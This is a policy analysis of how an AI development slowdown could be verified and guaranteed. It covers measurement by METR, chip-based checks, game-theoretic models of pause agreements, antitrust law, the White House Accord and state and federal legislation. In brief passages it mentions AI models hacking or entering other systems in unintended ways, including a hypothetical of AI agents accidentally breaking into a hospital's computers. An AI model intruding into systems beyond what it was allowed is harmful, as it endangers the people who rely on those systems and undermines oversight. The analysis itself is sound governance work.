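Anthropic let METR publish a finding of unusually rapid progress, which was in tension with Amodei's call to slow down. But the company was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have welcomed the finding.

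### Could anyone measure a slowdown?

The study suggests that even a checker with extensive access would struggle to use capability scores to confirm a modest slowdown. If Anthropic promised to reduce its pace from twice the old rate to one and a half times, for example, both figures would be within METR's range of uncertainty. METR might measure a change in pace more precisely than the pace itself, because some errors would affect the measurements before and after the change equally, but it would need enough new models to reveal a trend.

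Pauses may be too short for this kind of study. METR worked at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, while the company's delay in pretraining was due to last at least six weeks. An evaluator already inside the company could answer faster, especially a simple question such as whether a particular training run had begun.

A promise about what a company does is therefore easier to verify than one about how fast its models improve. An evaluator could look at the records of A's largest clusters and report only whether A had started pretraining before January. B would get the assurance it needed without learning how capable A's models were, which matters because rivals may cut corners when they know each other's position. A would also have little reason to censor a yes-or-no answer.

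However, a promise that is easy to verify may cover too little. A developer that delays pretraining can still continue reinforcement learning. Limits on training compute would miss other changes, since METR found that faster growth in compute did not explain the doubling at Anthropic.

OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity over time, giving the public another possible measure of pace. thezvi called the release an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before a product exists, and an unexpectedly rapid fall would suggest faster progress.

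Perplexity comparisons are fair only if every model predicts the same text, split into the same pieces, and none saw it in training. Perplexity is also a poor measure of skills that a model acquires later through reinforcement learning, or of how well it works as an agent. A company that publishes its own figures can leave out its newest model, so an outside evaluator would have to choose the text, run the test and confirm that no model was missing. Even then, perplexity would be most useful alongside other measures, such as the index METR used and how much computing power AI agents use for research.

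### Checks between governments

Governments that agree to restrain AI cannot rely on each other's courts or on an evaluator that both companies already know. In a 2025 survey of verification methods, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Because the methods overlap, a government that defeated one might still fail to hide its work from the others. But much of the technology had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

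A chip could also prevent a forbidden training run instead of just reporting it. In a design James Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025, a separate processor in a tamper-resistant casing would check whether the chip's work complied with agreed rules. If it worked, two governments could make binding commitments without trusting each other, because neither could gain much by cheating, even if the penalty were small. But the design would not control the many chips already in use without such a processor, and the governments would have to agree on who could change the rules.

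Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Anthropic had a similar commercial worry when it removed evidence from METR's report.

How soon a government learns of a violation also matters. An American assessment of the START treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and taking countermeasures in time. If two governments pause AI development, the time left for countermeasures could shrink.

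### An agreement with a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two countries that stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. One country is six months behind the other. Gan calculates that if it secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. It would take longer than six months because the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

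Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. A follower that secretly resumed after 12 months would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one that resumed after 24 months would catch up in 5.7. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, so the leader could look safe even though it would have less time to respond.

Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while the other gets 0.6. If the honest country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own programme and both get 1. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over keeping the agreement, and getting caught leaves it 2.2 worse off than if it had cheated successfully. To deter cheating, detection has to be at least 32% likely (0.7/2.2).

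A 32% chance of finding a violation soon enough is a low standard. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which is alarming if governments sometimes miscalculate. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors need to work more intensively to maintain even that 32% chance.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, so it will pay at most that much for monitoring. In Gan's example, the cost reaches this limit when the follower can catch up in 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but it would cost them more than they gain from cooperating.

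Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and both verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs one month to resume after finding a violation | 14.8 |
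| The leader needs two months to resume | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Cannot start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. Gan assumes it lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which gives both countries more reason to pay for monitoring and less reason to cheat. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months even without matched safety research.

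These dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan notes that he has no evidence for the values he puts on survival and control. He also assumes that inspectors never make a false accusation and that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to succeed no matter when in the pause it began. If that time shrank too as computing power grew, cooperation would last only 12.4 months. Mutual racing also remains a possible outcome throughout, so good monitoring makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will choose it.

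Another assumption is that a follower gains something decisive by overtaking the paused leader. In the example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. So the follower's temporary lead must be valuable for some other reason, perhaps because the follower can use it to attack or coerce the leader.

The result also changes if Gan replaces his mild payoffs with the risks in the scenario he based the model on, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. That danger gives both sides more reason to avoid a race, but at first the leader would rather let the follower cheat than start one, so its threat to resume isn't believable and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the threat becomes believable, but cooperation can last only until month 10.4.

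Whatever the exact dates, if chips keep accumulating during a pause, a secret return to training becomes faster and harder to answer. Negotiators could slow this process by limiting new chips as well as training. Rival American companies would have less time than Gan's two countries if they were close in both capability and computing power. Monitoring might also be cheaper for them, and at half the baseline cost, even Gan's follower with equal computing power could begin an agreement.

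### Sharing discoveries instead of inspecting laboratories

A draft model from GovAI suggests a way to manage with less inspection. In it, sharing discoveries sustains cooperation without verification.

A simple example shows why this could work. Suppose A and B each send the other discoveries worth 3 a month. If A kept its discoveries to itself for a month, it would gain 5 from having them exclusively, but B would notice without an inspector's help that nothing had arrived, and would stop sending its own. A would then lose 3 in every later month, so it does better to keep sharing if it expects the exchange to last at least two more months.

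But B can't see the discoveries A withholds. A could share nine ordinary discoveries and keep a tenth that might be worth more than the rest together. B would have to guess from A's later progress that something was missing, much like the problem METR had in explaining Anthropic's acceleration. Sharing therefore discourages a complete break more reliably than it discourages selective secrecy.

Sharing can also undermine the purpose of a slowdown. If A and B exchange methods for making models more capable, both may go faster. McCandlish removed so much from METR's report for this reason. A and B could limit the exchange to safety discoveries, but a developer that wanted to race might not care much about losing those.

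## Who can give an outside guarantee, and would it hold?

An evaluator who catches Developer B training in secret can publish the fact but cannot fine B or switch off its computers. Developer A's faction therefore wants a promise from someone who can punish B for cheating, or at least from B itself. The parties that can act fastest can usually also reverse their decisions fastest.

| Guarantor | What it can promise A | How it can enforce the promise | How it can take the promise back |
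|---|---|---|---|
| A rival | To hold back too | It can't, though A can resume its own work | At any time |
| Competition authorities | Not to sue over a plan that A has described to them | They choose their own cases but can't stop private suits | By withdrawing their approval |
| Courts | To uphold valid contracts and settlements | Orders and damages | Slowly, on appeal |
| A legislature | To bind every developer in its territory | Fines, inspections and bans | By passing another law |
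| The White House | To restrain B under powers the president already has | Export controls, contracts and investigations | Within a day |
| A foreign government | To restrain its own developers | Its own laws, mostly out of A's sight | Whenever it likes |

### What kept the peace after civil wars

The best-known evidence that outside guarantees work comes from civil wars. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The combatants settled about a fifth of them by negotiation, compared with 55% of wars between states. She thought disarmament explained the difference. Two states can make peace and keep their armies, so neither is much worse off if the other cheats. A government and its rebels have to merge their forces, which leaves each side vulnerable to attack by the other while they do it. Disarming in stages doesn't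 solve this, because at some point one side becomes too weak to defend itself, and the other can wait until then to attack.

The combatants held serious talks in 17 of the wars. In six of these an outside power guaranteed the settlement, and all six settlements lasted at least five years, which was Walter's test of success. The other 11 had no guarantee, and only two of them, Colombia and Yemen, produced a lasting settlement. Walter thought these exceptions supported her theory, because the parties there had no organised armies of their own to disband. Long, deadlocked or deadly wars were somewhat more likely to end in a settlement, but none of these factors predicted success as well as a guarantee.

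In her account, a guarantor's promise is believable if the guarantor has its own interest in keeping it, is able and willing to punish whichever side cheats, and shows its resolve, for example by stationing troops in advance. Temporary guarantors did badly. In Laos and Vietnam, fighting resumed soon after foreign forces withdrew.

The guarantees varied greatly in strength. When Sudan's war ended in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie gave the southern rebels little more than his word that they would be safe. But the settlement also gave the south its own government and half the posts in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, the parties agreed on little except a coalition cabinet, and 14,000 American troops backed the deal. Parties seem to need weaker outside guarantees when they keep more power of their own. In a later book, Walter emphasised effective power-sharing pacts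 as well as guarantees.

Six cases are few, and there are other reasons to doubt that guarantees alone explain the outcomes. Outside powers can choose where to get involved, and may prefer wars already close to a settlement. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether guarantees have to be forceful. Only 260 unarmed United Nations peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers backed Nicaragua's 1989 settlement, one of Walter's six. Sudan's peace lasted until 1983, nine years after Haile Selassie lost his throne, so something other than his promise must have helped to keep it. Walter also counted Lebanon's war as settled in 1976, but many historians treat the fighting there as a single war that ended in 1990.

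Unlike a rebel army that has given up its weapons, A would still have its staff, chips and models after a three-month pause. Its position is more like that of a state after a ceasefire, so by Walter's reasoning it should need a weaker guarantee. That conclusion no longer holds if a lead in AI compounds, because A might then never recover.

### A rival's promise and the Sherman Act

A most wants a promise from B, but competition law makes that promise risky to obtain and hard to enforce. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so A runs little risk even if B sees A's pause and independently decides to pause too.

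Conditional restraint is riskier. If A offers to pause provided that B does, B's acceptance could create an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has acted against companies that invited a competitor to collude, even when the competitor didn't accept.

Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as automatically illegal, but they judge most other agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the choice between these two approaches would decide the outcome for an agreement to slow AI. A promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But A's faction wants to stop B from racing, and the second promise would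 not do that.

A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that competing on price would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them, but a company's lawyers could hardly promise that it would be.

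The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause.

| Arrangement | What A can count on | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Only what it can observe | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each hires the same auditor, which can order pauses | The auditor's judgement and each developer's contract with it | Moderate, because one developer's failed test can stop another's work |
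| They sign an agreement with checks and penalties | A detailed promise from B, if the agreement is lawful | High |
| A law orders them all to pause | The state's power to punish B | Very low |

Felstead notes that notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more effective but also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had made an agreement. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so if the pause were unlawful, A could also lose the ability to enforce it against B in court.

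### Approval in advance, or an exemption?

Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC about a plan before carrying it out. The Justice Department responds with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. If A and B described a six-week pause and received a favourable letter, their lawyers could show it to the directors. But the letter wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department could later decide to sue. The two agencies have also opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect safety work.

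The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers another route. Courts must judge joint research ventures covered by the law under the rule of reason, and members who notify the government in time are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. This could help A and B test models together. But Holland & Knight consider the protection only partial, and the law seems a poor fit for a pause because its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research.

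Congress could go further and exempt safety agreements altogether. The argument for this is that fear of litigation may deter useful agreements. But *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an exemption. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. Another thought Congress might write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily revise their guidance. For A's faction this flexibility is also a weakness, because the agencies could easily withdraw an assurance. A third expert wanted the government to regulate AI developers in advance instead of relying on cooperation between them.

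Felstead opposes a general exemption but would allow a narrow one, with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. A narrow exemption seems the better course if Congress won't order a pause itself. It could, for example, cover only delays that an independent evaluator recommends, limit them to a fixed number of weeks, and bar any discussion of prices or customers. This would remove a reason for B to refuse, though B would still have to want to pause.

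### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the wording, in which the signatories describe four layers of controls:

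- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

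The first layer covers training, so it addresses the kind of accident OpenAI had in July. But none of the four layers requires a company to slow down, so B could comply with all of them while racing.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it sets no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it has no common auditor or testing method. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the government committee that reviews foreign investment criticizes the accord. That committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and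 the negotiator thought any government lawyer would strike out both words. The companies used "will" only when promising to meet regularly to set standards.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC could punish companies that break their public promises. The commission can act against deceptive statements, and the signatories declared that their companies were "committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it. But a company could point to the vaguer wording elsewhere in its defense.

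On 3 December the companies and the White House added dates to the accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place, CNA reports. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January which auditor a company has hired, but they don't ensure that the auditor is strict.

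The president also has little desire to guarantee a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up his terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves. By Walter's standards, a guarantor with so little interest in the promise isn't believable, however much power he has.

### A guarantor that can act in a day

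The White House has the power to give an outside guarantee. Its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 kept the models off the market for 19 days. Forlini (2026) reports that the government worked with the company on security before allowing the models back. Congress could hardly have acted as quickly, and a competition case can take years.

A's faction would struggle to rely on this power because its use is unpredictable. That same month, Trump signed an executive order under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The White House then decided to keep the details of the review secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that such reviews are reasonable, but argues that a review without published criteria depends on relationships and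 often on politics. She points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Without a public threshold, A can't tell whether a review that stopped its own model would also stop B's.

Presidents can also reverse these policies easily. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety required developers to share safety test results for their most powerful models. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. Trump brought back a form of government review 17 months after revoking the order. An earlier draft of his new order allowed 90 days for the review, but he postponed signing it after industry objections, and the final version allowed 30, according to PPC Land (2026). A developer that planned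 around any one of these policies would have had to change its plans within two years.

The government can also press companies without relying on the accord. The FTC is investigating several AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force, with the FTC's chairman as a vice chair, is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. These efforts might make B more careful, because B could have to pay for the damage its agents cause. But they punish harm after it happens and don't stop B from training while A waits.

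### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a wider dialogue on AI. They haven't agreed on a name for the dialogue, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. They planned another exchange by November.

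If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could use the reporting channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel wouldn't give A's faction any assurance about Chinese developers, because neither government has promised to slow them down.

No higher authority could hold Washington and Beijing to a promise. Walter argues that states often cooperate anyway because they keep enough strength to survive being cheated. The two governments might therefore manage small exchanges without a guarantor, as long as neither believes that a short lead in AI could become permanent.

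The European Union has influence over American developers because they want to sell there. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a dangerous general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the European market. That could reduce what B gains by releasing early, but it wouldn't stop B from training the model in California or using it internally.

### What state laws already require

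California's SB 53, which protects employees who report dangers, also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general reporting deadline of 72 hours.

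Neither law sets a waiting period for new models or requires an official to approve them. But SB 53 can make a voluntary promise somewhat firmer. If A's faction persuaded management to write a six-week delay into the published framework, A would have to follow it or publish a change with its reasons. The state could fine A up to $1 million for each violation. That fine is too small to deter a company that expects to gain much more by releasing early, although a public breach would also hurt its reputation. The attorneys general obtained a firmer promise from OpenAI, because a court can enforce its terms.

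Congress could override the state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked it to override those that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Democrats and some Republicans have resisted such attempts, according to Mondaq's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls For Preempting State Laws* (2026). Replacing state laws with a weak federal one could leave A's faction with less protection than it has now.

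### Five principles for Congress

The companies have proposed something stronger. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. The law would, among other things, build on recent and pending state laws. OpenAI argued that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no private company can match. This is a good argument for a public guarantor. In the imagined case, the regulator had to judge the faction's warning without seeing the model, but an agency with its own experts and computers could test the model itself.

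In his own proposal that month, Amodei called for mandatory tests for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under Anthropic's plan, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reports that the plan would let the government block risky models and would create a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient. Congress would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

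In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must have their models tested and audited.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace the frontier of AI.

The first three would mainly help the government find out what developers are doing, and the last two would slow them down. Amodei's proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. If there are six more generations of models, as Häggström assumes, the waits would total 360 to 540 days, compared with 84 under Anthropic's own 14-day rule. The total delay would be smaller if developers did other useful research during the waits. Like any limit on internal use, the wait would be hard to verify.

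Such a law would give A's faction most of what it wants, since it would bind both companies without any agreement between them. A later Congress could repeal it, but only in public and with enough votes. But no such law existed as of early December 2026, and Congress could take years to pass one, while A's model might be ready in weeks.

### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require the whole industry to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Unless AI evaluators have the kind of legal backing that bank supervisors have, he expects them to become as dependent on their clients as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was on Enron, whose accounts it approved before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also mentions a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former FTC chair,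 that the commission could enforce existing law more aggressively.

His argument about enforcement is a reason to pass a law, even if it is also a reason not to let Anthropic draft it. David Sacks's main objection in November was the burden on small companies, which lawmakers can reduce. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A waiting period also requires much less staff and paperwork from a small company than a long list of tests.

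The law can still favour the leader in another way. If every developer must wait 90 days between generations, the law protects A's lead over B. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, B can continue until it catches up. A would then have more reason to oppose the law, and the public would have two developers at the frontier instead of one. Legislators can't avoid affecting the race, so they should decide which effect they want.

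### Who restrains the guarantor?

A government strong enough to stop B may also misuse that strength. Syria, for example, sent a large force to Lebanon in 1976 and kept troops there until 2005. The American government is a customer as well as a possible guarantor, and it has already put pressure on Anthropic in the dispute over military uses of AI. If it required A to hold back a model from the public but kept using the model itself, A's restraint would make the government more powerful without making the model safer.

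*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between countries, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy their independence. A promise made today might not hold once power shifts, because a country with overwhelming AI could gain far more by breaking its word than it would lose in reputation. Its intentions might also change, because new people take office or because power changes those already there. American policy on reviewing AI models changed direction twice between 2023 and 2026, without any such increase in power.

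A government could try to commit itself with a public promise. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough, since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. They also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make the feared action very difficult or impossible. Some of the mechanisms they consider depend on technology that doesn't yet exist.

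They are more hopeful when the other side is uncertain. Suppose a rival government sees a 50% chance that AI could give any country overwhelming power, a 40% chance that the United States would gain that power first if so, and a 30% chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined risk is 6%. If the rival would consider a preventive attack at any risk above 5%, the United States doesn't have to prove that it is harmless. Lowering the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse from 30% to 20% would bring the combined risk down to 4%.

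A's faction may be able to accept an imperfect guarantor for the same reason. It only needs to believe that the government will restrain B for as long as A is holding back, not that the government will always act well. Congress could make this easier to believe by fixing the waiting period in law, publishing the test that triggers it, and letting any developer sue if officials exempted a rival. The same rules would have to cover the government's own use of the model, or officials could exempt themselves while restraining B.
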